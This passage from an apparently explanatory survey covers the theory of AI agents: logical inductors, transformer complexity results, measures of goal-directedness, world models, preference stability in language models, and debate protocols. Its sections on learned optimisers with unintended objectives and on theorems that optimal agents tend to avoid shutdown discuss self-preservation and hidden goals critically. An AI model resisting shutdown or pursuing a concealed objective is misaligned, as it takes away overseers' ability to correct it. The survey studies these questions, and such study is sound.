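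A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these statements at 60 cents. The same argument works for a trader that buys below 99 cents, or any other price under a dollar, so the price of the nth statement on day n must tend to a dollar. Its proof doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ, so for large n the inductor prices the statement near a dollar long before it is proved.

### Prices that no trader can beat

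To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues first combine all the traders into one. They list every polynomial-time trader by pairing each Turing machine with each polynomial and stopping the machine when its time runs out. Each trader gets a budget, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has left. The combined trader, called the trading firm, makes a weighted sum of these trades. Trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so the firm can never lose more than 2 dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's trades.

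A market maker then sets prices against the firm. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowering it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1 dollar. Because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain, whatever turns out to be true. A computer can find only approximate prices, so the market maker lets the firm gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to less than a dollar, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader.

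In the palindrome example, a sceptical trader might sell as many shares as the first trader buys, holding the price at 75 cents. Each proof then costs the sceptic 25 cents, so a budget of a dollar runs out after four proofs. If nobody else is selling, the price has to rise to at least 90 cents before the first trader stops buying.

The market maker sets prices by trying every possible list of prices. For 100 statements priced in whole cents there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists, and the real algorithm needs finer prices and more statements as the days go on. Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They present the method as an ideal for judging practical methods, as Solomonoff's predictor is for prediction.

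### What follows from the criterion

The main properties hold for every logical inductor, however it works:

| Property | What Garrabrant and colleagues proved |
|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every statement approaches a limit |
| Coherence | The limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the axioms refute |
| Learning theorems | If a polynomial-time program lists a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth one on day n tends to 1 |
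| Learning frequencies | If no trader can predict certain digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.1 on the day its turn comes |
| Learning relationships | If exactly one of several statements is true, their prices tend to add up to 1, even before anyone knows which one it is |
| Self-knowledge | Prices of statements about the inductor's own current prices become accurate, with an error that tends to 0 |

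Each proof describes a trader that would get rich if the property failed. To prove convergence, suppose the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time with only one share at risk.

A logical inductor can price statements about its own prices without paradox. For each n, logicians can construct a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A share in the statement would be worth a dollar if the price were 70 cents, because the statement would be true, and nothing if the price were 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price tends to 80 cents as n grows, so close that no trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will be on. Trades must be continuous because there might be no stable price if a trader could switch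 from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents.

The inductor also becomes confident, within limits, that its axioms are consistent. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" tends to a dollar as n grows. The price of "no proof of any length leads to a contradiction" does not, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approximate beliefs that are even weakly coherent, avoid certainty without proof, and also approach certainty about a general law as they take in more of its cases.

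All these properties are asymptotic. Convergence and coherence concern prices in the limit of infinitely many days. The learning results are more useful, because they concern the price on day n of a statement whose proof may come much later. But they don't determine how large n must be before the price is accurate. We could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero for the first billion days, and it would still be a logical inductor.

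No algorithm can remove this weakness completely. Suppose we could compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against smaller and smaller margins. No program can do that for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory of logical inductors gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation a given task needs.

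### What depends on the machine and what doesn't

The traders run in polynomial time, so the criterion is the same on every reasonable machine. If no trader on a Turing machine can exploit the prices, then no trader on a random-access machine (RAM) can either, and vice versa.

A limit of n² steps would not have had this effect, because a market could then be safe from all quadratic-time Turing machines but not from all quadratic-time RAMs. The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that linear-time traders would give a weaker inductor. They chose polynomial time because it is closed under the operations they needed. For example, if a program can list a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, it can also list just the 1st, 4th, 9th and so on. The inductor therefore also learns to price the n²-th theorem correctly by day n, and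 the choice to check one new statement per day makes little difference.

But the criterion doesn't single out one inductor. We can change an inductor's prices on any finite number of days and it will still meet the criterion, so two inductors can disagree about everything for as long as we like. They can also disagree in the limit, as we can show by relabelling. Add symbols c₁, c₂, c₃, … to the language, each standing for a yes-or-no fact that the axioms leave open. The first n symbols have 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, whose limit prices add up to a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that statements with short descriptions keep relatively high prices unless the axioms refute them. For large n, "all true" therefore has a limit price above the average, so some other combination has a limit price below the average.

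For every symbol c that is false in that other combination, we can swap "c" with "not c" throughout the market. If a trader could exploit the relabelled market, it could exploit the original one by relabelling its trades, so the relabelled market is also a logical inductor. Its limit price for the other combination equals the original market's limit price for "all true", so the two inductors' prices for that combination differ even in the limit.

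This resembles AIXI's dependence on its prior, but it does less damage. A dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. An inductor's prices don't affect what the deductive process outputs next, so an inductor recovers from any bad start. Any two inductors with the same axioms agree in the limit on every statement that the axioms prove or refute, and any theorem that follows from the criterion alone holds for every inductor. But at any given time, two inductors can assign different probabilities to an open conjecture.

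### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions. It can't choose what to think about, so it can't concentrate on one conjecture. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, names this as a drawback. The paper adds that nobody knows whether inductors have sensible beliefs about what would follow if a false statement were true.

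An agent needs such beliefs to compare its options. Suppose a program has to choose between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. It uses an inductor to estimate how much money it will get if it takes the 5 and how much if it takes the 10, then picks the option with the larger estimate. The program is deterministic, so it will take only one of them, and the statement that it takes the other is false. Given enough time, the inductor will assign that statement a probability close to zero.

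The expected amount then depends on a ratio of two tiny prices. If "the program takes the 10" costs 0.01 cents and "the program takes the 10 and gets nothing" costs 0.009 cents, the inductor gives a 90% probability to getting nothing. A trader that sells the second statement can gain only 0.009 cents per share, and its total gain can stay finite as the prices shrink, so the criterion doesn't force the ratio to become accurate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses this choice to show that such an agent need not learn to take the 10. If the program expects nothing from the 10, it takes the 5, and the expectation is never tested. This is the same trap that AIXI can fall into, and it arises when the inductor's prices determine what the agent does.

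Exploration is the obvious remedy here too, and self-referential statements are a convenient way to schedule it. The agent can take an unusual action whenever the statement "my price today is below 1 cent" is true, and no trader can predict this much better than by giving the statement a 1% chance. But exploring can mislead the agent. Suppose another program rewards the agent according to a forecast of the agent's deliberate choice, and can't predict when the agent will explore. Exploring then doesn't change the reward, so the agent concludes that its choice doesn't matter, although a different deliberate choice would have changed the forecast and therefore the reward.

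The other obstacle in the same post concerns commitments. Suppose someone offers to pay an agent 100 dollars if a distant digit of π is even, but only if the agent would pay 1 dollar when it is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent should want to be one that would pay. Once it knows the digit is odd, paying seems to lose a dollar for nothing. If a coin decided the payment instead, a Bayesian agent could evaluate whole policies with its original prior. An inductor has no fixed prior over the results of calculations that it could return to, only earlier prices that may be badly wrong.

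Another approach is to train the inductor on hypothetical outcomes. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, the agent looks at what earlier versions of itself did and rewards traders that correctly predicted the outcome of each action. Benson-Tilsen calls this a natural baseline but expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. These are false predictions about an action that stop the agent from taking it, so they are never tested.

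Even a perfectly sound proof can stop an agent from doing something harmless. In a problem called Troll Bridge, crossing a bridge is worth 10 points and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10 points, if the agent crosses although its axioms are inconsistent. The agent accepts whatever its axioms prove, and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the axioms prove that crossing costs 10 points. The agent will then stay put unless its axioms are inconsistent.
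2. So if it crosses anyway, its axioms are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does cost 10 points.
3. The axioms therefore prove that if "crossing costs 10 points" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement.

The agent doesn't cross, although its axioms are consistent and the bridge is safe. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes an easy fix, which is to keep beliefs about what an action would cause separate from ordinary conditional probabilities. The proof then doesn't have to change what the agent expects from crossing. But this leaves unexplained where the separate beliefs come from, and the post's goal is a solution in which the agent crosses while still assigning probability 1 to everything it has proved.

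### Testing promises of reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what would have happened. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. It chooses one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the options it rejected. Where logical induction has traders, this theory has hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

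- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

These conditions solve the problem of the 5 and the 10. With the rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis always recommends the 10 and predicts a reward of 1. That prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent must take the 10 nearly all the time.

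The theory also covers a choice that leads to a contradiction for an agent that knows every logical truth. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that could foresee its own choice would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for that option is always right. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that computationally bounded agents can meet the theory's conditions.

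Oesterheld and colleagues often define the hypotheses by a time limit such as t² to keep the notation simple. Which rules meet such a limit can depend on the machine. Their results also hold for broader classes, so one can remove this dependence by using polynomial time instead.

The agent considers only the reward for the present decision, so the theory gives no special weight to an option that ruins all later decisions. The agent also has to act on a promise to test it. If a hypothesis keeps recommending a dangerous action and promising a high reward, the agent has to take that action repeatedly, much as BayesExp does.

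The conditions also don't determine what happens when two of these agents play a game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the agents can settle into any pattern of play that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, this includes mutual cooperation, but the conditions don't guarantee it. This freedom affects what the agents do and how much reward they get, whereas the freedom left by the logical induction criterion affects only beliefs.

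More recent work on agents that model each other also relies on fixed points. Meulemans and colleagues define a predictor that can reason about agents like itself by consulting an oracle. The oracle's answers must match what the predictor will compute, which depends on those answers. Meulemans and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that a consistent oracle and predictor exist, and a similar argument proves that the market maker's prices exist. A logical inductor, however, needs no oracle.

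Programs that read each other's source code face a similar problem. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a time limit that its opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects, even if it has strong evidence, short of proof, that the opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that such a program has not yet proved or refuted. It describes nearly all possible designs for these programs as unexplored.

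## Trained networks: agreed as computers, disputed as agents

Theorists start with a definition of AIXI or a logical inductor and work out how anything that fits it must behave, whereas with a trained network they start with the behaviour. Most current AI systems are built around a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the next one. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well. Complexity theorists have worked out quite precisely what the resulting program can compute. But there are several definitions of what it would mean for the program to have a goal, and they can give conflicting results for the same network.

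### What one pass can compute

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work without increasing the number of sequential steps.

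This makes a single pass similar to a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about the comparison. If the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n digits for an input of length n, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. TC⁰ lies within P, and theorists believe it is much smaller, but the survey lists the question as open.

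A circuit of this kind can easily recognize palindromes, because one layer can compare each symbol with its mirror image and another can check that every comparison succeeded. Following a ball under one of five cups through a long list of rearrangements is harder. An ordinary program makes one small update per rearrangement, but theorists don't expect any fixed number of parallel layers to be enough. In experiments with a task of this type, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that, in most cases, transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options.

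### Polynomially many steps give exactly P

A transformer can also write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens solve exactly the problems in P. The proof is a simulation in each direction, as with Turing machines and random-access machines.

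To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token per step, which records the new state, the symbols written and the movements of the heads. It never writes out the whole tape. To find the symbol under a head, it does the following:

1. Add up all the recorded movements to get the head's current position.
2. Find the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the cell still has its original content.

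Attention computes averages, not sums, so the same head position of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token but 3/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by pairing the first number with 1/10 and the second with 1/20. The points (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) lie in the same direction from the origin, so they become identical when the network scales them to the same length. Any other head position gives a different direction. Transformers already do this kind of scaling in layer normalisation.

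In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate each pass by going through all the tokens so far. With n input tokens and t intermediate ones, there are n + t passes over at most n + t tokens each. For a million tokens in total, that is up to 10¹² comparisons. Each comparison involves short numbers, so it adds only a factor of a fixed power of log(n + t). If TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine with several tapes solves in on the order of t steps, and CoT(t) is the class that transformers solve with t intermediate tokens, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

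```
TIME(t)  ⊆  CoT(t)  ⊆  TIME(n² + t²)
```

The overhead is at most about a square, which is the usual price of moving between machine models.

Theorems about Turing machines now carry over to transformers. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) used this to prove that transformers can solve more problems with more intermediate tokens. The standard proof of the corresponding result for Turing machines relies on a universal machine. Le and colleagues note that it is unclear what a universal transformer would be, so they used Turing machines in their proof instead. A Turing machine can solve in t³ steps any problem that a transformer solves with t tokens. It can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, and a transformer can simulate those t⁹ steps with t⁹ tokens, so transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t.

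To narrow this gap, they proved that every increase from r to r^(1 + ε) tokens lets transformers solve new problems, for any ε > 0 and any reasonable r of at least n. They first supposed that a small increase, such as from n² to n^2.02 tokens, let transformers solve no new problems. By padding inputs with meaningless symbols, they showed that the next small increase wouldn't either, and so on up to the large increase. This contradicted their earlier result that the large increase does let transformers solve new problems.

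Transformers also match Turing machines in their use of memory. The context window is the number of tokens that the network can read at once. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Li and Wang that a transformer with a window of size s can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with s tape cells, up to a constant factor in s. The strong form of the invariance thesis requires this constant-factor match in memory. For Turing machines that store data in queues instead of on tapes, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) gives a transformer whose window is proportional to the machine's memory and whose chain of thought is proportional to the machine's running time.

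### What the simulations assume

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine needs several idealisations. The length of the numbers in the network must grow logarithmically with the length of the computation. Attention must average equally over the best matches and ignore everything else, whereas real networks use softmax, which gives every token some weight. Each position must attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and the network must be able to normalise a chosen part of its data.

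Later constructions remove some of these assumptions and add others. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use softmax and very short numbers, but their network grows slowly with the length of the computation. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, keep the size of the network fixed. This is how the constructions compare when they simulate t steps of a Turing machine:

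| Construction | Attention | What has to grow | Tokens written, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Equal average of best matches | Digits per number, as log t | t |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* | Softmax | Width, as log t, and the number of weights, as t(log t)² | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Digits per number, as t | Exponential in t |
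| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Depth and width, as log t, and digits, as log log t | t |

Jiang and colleagues' simulation shows that fixed softmax transformers can compute everything a Turing machine can, but its overhead is exponential, so it doesn't show that P is the same for both. The other three simulations do, but each relies on an idealisation.

No physical network meets any of these conditions for every input length, because its context window and numerical precision are fixed. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, but theorists still model it as a random-access machine.

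A more serious limitation is that these theorems concern weights constructed by hand, which training may never find. To test whether their theory predicts what training achieves, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus with a standard search method. Models that wrote one long chain of thought failed beyond a certain length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem suggests giving such a model more precise numbers, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Making the model larger did help, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem suggests. Small models reliably solved very hard Sudokus when they periodically summarised their work and continued from the summary alone.

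### Searching for a goal, or only seeming to

None of this shows whether a network is pursuing a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce an optimiser whose objective differs from the one the trainers intended. Suppose one network finds its way through a maze by comparing routes, and another has memorised the right turn at every junction. They behave identically in that maze, but only the first is an optimiser under this definition.

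*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) used behaviour instead. It defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming that it optimises some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. In the paper's example, a mouse can turn left or right to reach a piece of cheese and turns towards it 80% of the time. The score for each prediction is the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse did. Giving each direction a 50% chance gets an average score of ln(1/2) = −0.69. If we assume that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes, we can predict an 80% chance that it turns towards the cheese, which gets an average score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69.

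The two maze networks score the same on this measure because it depends only on their behaviour. A theorem about Hubinger and colleagues' optimisers therefore need not hold for everything MacDermott and colleagues would call goal-directed. With machine models, differences in internal design don't matter as long as the answers are the same and the running times are polynomially related.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that measures like MacDermott's confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. They compare an agent with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

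```
goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)
```

We can apply both measures to four mice. We count the chance of getting the cheese as the result, and observe only where the cheese is and which way the mouse turns.

| Mouse | MacDermott and colleagues' measure | Everitt and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns towards the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
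| Turns towards it 80% of the time, and is too clumsy to do better | 0.19 | 1 |
| Turns towards it 80% of the time, but could do so always | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Always turns away, but could always turn towards it | 0.69 | −1 |

The last mouse scores 0.69 on the first measure because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese as the first mouse's. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and a simple way to make the score negative in such cases.

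In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, all now long superseded, on tasks with toy blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. Models could estimate a block's height well when that was their only task, because they measured the block many times and averaged the results, but they often measured too few times when they also had to build the tower. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts urging them to try hard helped only somewhat.

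Measured goal-directedness also depends on which outcomes the utility function is defined over. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because any such measure only shows how well a particular formal model fits the system. They ask, for example, whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, these goals predict the same behaviour.

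That objection weakens if we can test the mouse in many different mazes. But then we have to choose the mazes, and no finite number of them rules out every alternative goal.

### Recovering a world model from competent behaviour

Another approach infers what an agent must know from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Researchers also use the term more loosely, applying it to video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

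Richens and colleagues consider an agent that takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal of this kind. They proved that anyone who can query such an agent can work out each transition probability p, with an error of at most

```
√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
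```

For p = 0.5 and an optimal agent, a depth of n = 51 limits the error to 0.1, and n = 5,001 limits it to 0.01. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one needs roughly twice the depth for the same accuracy.

The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to turn left or right and then press the lever 100 times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent turns right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. As we vary k, its choice switches at about 30, so its policy contains the information that the door opens about 30% of the time.

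This theorem holds for any architecture and any training method, and it does not assume that the agent is rational. In that respect it resembles results about P more than anything else in the theory of agents does, because the proof uses only a level of competence that very different systems could share. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also showed that the agent can be much less general, because it only has to handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

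Trained agents don't quite satisfy the theorem's premise. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents completely failed some goals at every depth tested. For those goals δ is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank at about the rate the theorem gives for fully competent agents. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment.

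The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful for rare events. If p = 0.001 and n = 51, the error bound is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent could behave as though the event never happens. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model.

The theorem does not determine the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues say that any two of environment, goal and policy help to determine the third, and their method needs the goal to find the environment. A network could have a perfect model of the lever and the door and still have any goal, or none beyond the instructions in its input.

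### Do language models have stable preferences?

Many theorems about ideal agents assume a utility function. A utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite list of outcomes only if the agent can compare any two of them and never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models meet these conditions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then had 23 models choose the preferred outcome from two at a time, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

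In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Coin-toss answers would have produced cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles. Larger models also had more definite preferences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation around it, and found that these utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

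The conclusion goes further than the test supports. For each pair of outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues asked the question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" would choose each outcome half the time and be recorded as indifferent. This is a reasonable way to remove the effect of order, but it means that a low rate of cycles describes an average over many separate conversations. In any one conversation, the answer could still depend on how the question is phrased.

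Other experiments have found that presentation strongly affects models' answers. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that models favour particular option letters whatever the options are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers about cultural values were unstable across question formats and changed erratically when a prompt asked for a particular cultural perspective. Richens and colleagues likewise point to evidence that current agents don't satisfy the axioms of rational choice. These axioms demand more than an absence of cycles, so a model can avoid cycles and still violate them.

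Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B walk through a grid to a target square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. But when they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time.

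We could describe this as a small error in pursuing the stated goal, or as successful pursuit of a goal that gives some value to keys. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the network's internal activity. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some mistakes may come from wrong beliefs about positions. They note that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

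### Which thing is the agent?

We can apply these tests only if we know what we are testing. AIXI is one agent with one history, but a company can run the same weights in millions of conversations at once, each with its own history and usually without access to the others. If an agent is something that acts on everything it has observed so far, each conversation is a separate agent and the weights are their shared policy. But a conversation may last only minutes, so a theorem about an agent's long-run behavior may not apply to it.

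According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), the computational power of a system built on a fixed model depends on the external memory and context management that engineers add. If a system saves notes and reads them in later conversations, it may make more sense to treat the weights and notes together as the agent, rather than the weights alone.

Another candidate is the persona. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The same weights can play a cautious doctor in one conversation and a reckless pirate in another, and in a debate two copies can argue for opposite answers. The agent could also be a group of instances acting together, for example when one splits a large task into parts and passes them to others.

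For a computer, it makes little difference where we draw the boundary. Polynomial time is closed under composition, so we can treat two programs that run one after the other as a single program. Preferences don't combine this way. Suppose three personas rank three outcomes as follows:

- The first prefers x to y and y to z.
- The second prefers y to z and z to x.
- The third prefers z to x and x to y.

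Each persona is consistent, but if they vote, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two to one. This is a cycle, so no utility function fits the group's choices. The same happens if a random persona answers each question and we count the majority answer as the preference of the weights. A theorem that requires consistent preferences would then apply to every persona but not to the weights.

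Groups also make it harder to measure a single member's goals. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice compete for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, so we can't interpret either mouse's behaviour without assuming something about what it believes about the other.

### Testing a theorem about power

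*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves one of the best-known theorems about the dangers of ideal agents: in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

The core of the argument is counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue, and continuing lets it reach any one of three other final states. Its reward depends only on the final state. Four different reward values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of these, so continuing is optimal in the other 18. The theorem generalises this to any environment in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus additional options.

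To apply it to a trained network, we have to check at least three premises:

- **The policy is optimal for some reward function.** The trained agents of Richens and colleagues and the language models of Everitt and colleagues both fall short of this. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, weakened the premise. It is enough that changing some parameter of the decision process can redirect its choices in a suitable way.
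- **All assignments of rewards count equally.** Training doesn't pick goals at random. If developers reward a model for stopping when someone asks it to, they are trying to produce one of the 6 cases, and the fact that there are 18 others doesn't show that they will fail.
- **We have the right list of states.** If we distinguish five ways of being shut down, say by what happens to the saved weights, there are eight final states, and shutdown is best in 5/8 of the assignments. For a robot in a maze the list may be obvious, but for a language model it is not.

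Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, addressed the second premise. They considered only goals that are compatible with the rewards the agent received in training, and put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it met in training. The training rewards don't limit how the agent values the new states. If the four final states in the example are all new, 18 of the 24 assignments again favour continuing, however well the agent behaved before.

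The proof assumes that the network has learned a goal, but the definitions above disagree about whether it has. It also assumes that training selects randomly among the compatible goals. Networks usually carry patterns over from training to new situations, so a model that has learned to stop on request in a thousand settings may well do so in the next one. But it may instead have learned to stop only where it expects a penalty for continuing, and the thousand good results would look the same either way. To replace the random choice with a realistic one, researchers would have to measure how often training produces each kind of goal, and they would first have to agree on how to tell which goal a network has.

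## Debate protocols: alignment theorems that need no agent model

One part of alignment theory proves theorems about games that AI systems play in front of a judge, without asking what goal a network has. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for competing answers to a question, with a human deciding which wins. If each system can expose the other's false statements, the best way to win may be to tell the truth, and people could then supervise work that they couldn't check alone. This depends on the paper's central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

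To see how much such a judge could settle in principle, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters, or provers, unlimited computing power. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that gets the right answer if both provers play optimally. PSPACE is also the class of problems that parallel machines can solve in polynomial time.

### A debate about a formula

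The proof uses formulas like those in satisfiability, but with "there is" or "for every" in front of each variable. For example:

```
there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that
(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)
```

Alice says this is true and Bob says it is false. They choose values for the variables from left to right, Alice for each "there is" variable and Bob for each "for every" variable. The judge then checks whether the chosen values satisfy the clauses. Alice should start by making x true, which satisfies the first clause. Whatever Bob chooses for y, she gives z the opposite value, which satisfies the other two. If she made x false, Bob would make y false and the first clause would fail.

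Each move leaves a claim of the same kind with one fewer variable. If the current claim is true, Alice can keep it true to the end, and if it is false, Bob can keep it false. A debate over a formula with 100 variables takes only 100 moves, and the judge doesn't have to see every combination of values. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to deciding whether a formula of this kind is true, just as every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, where Alice would make all the choices.

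Irving and colleagues use the same method to debate how many primes there are in a range. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 15, when there are six. In each round she splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her previous claim, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one:

| Range | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
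| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
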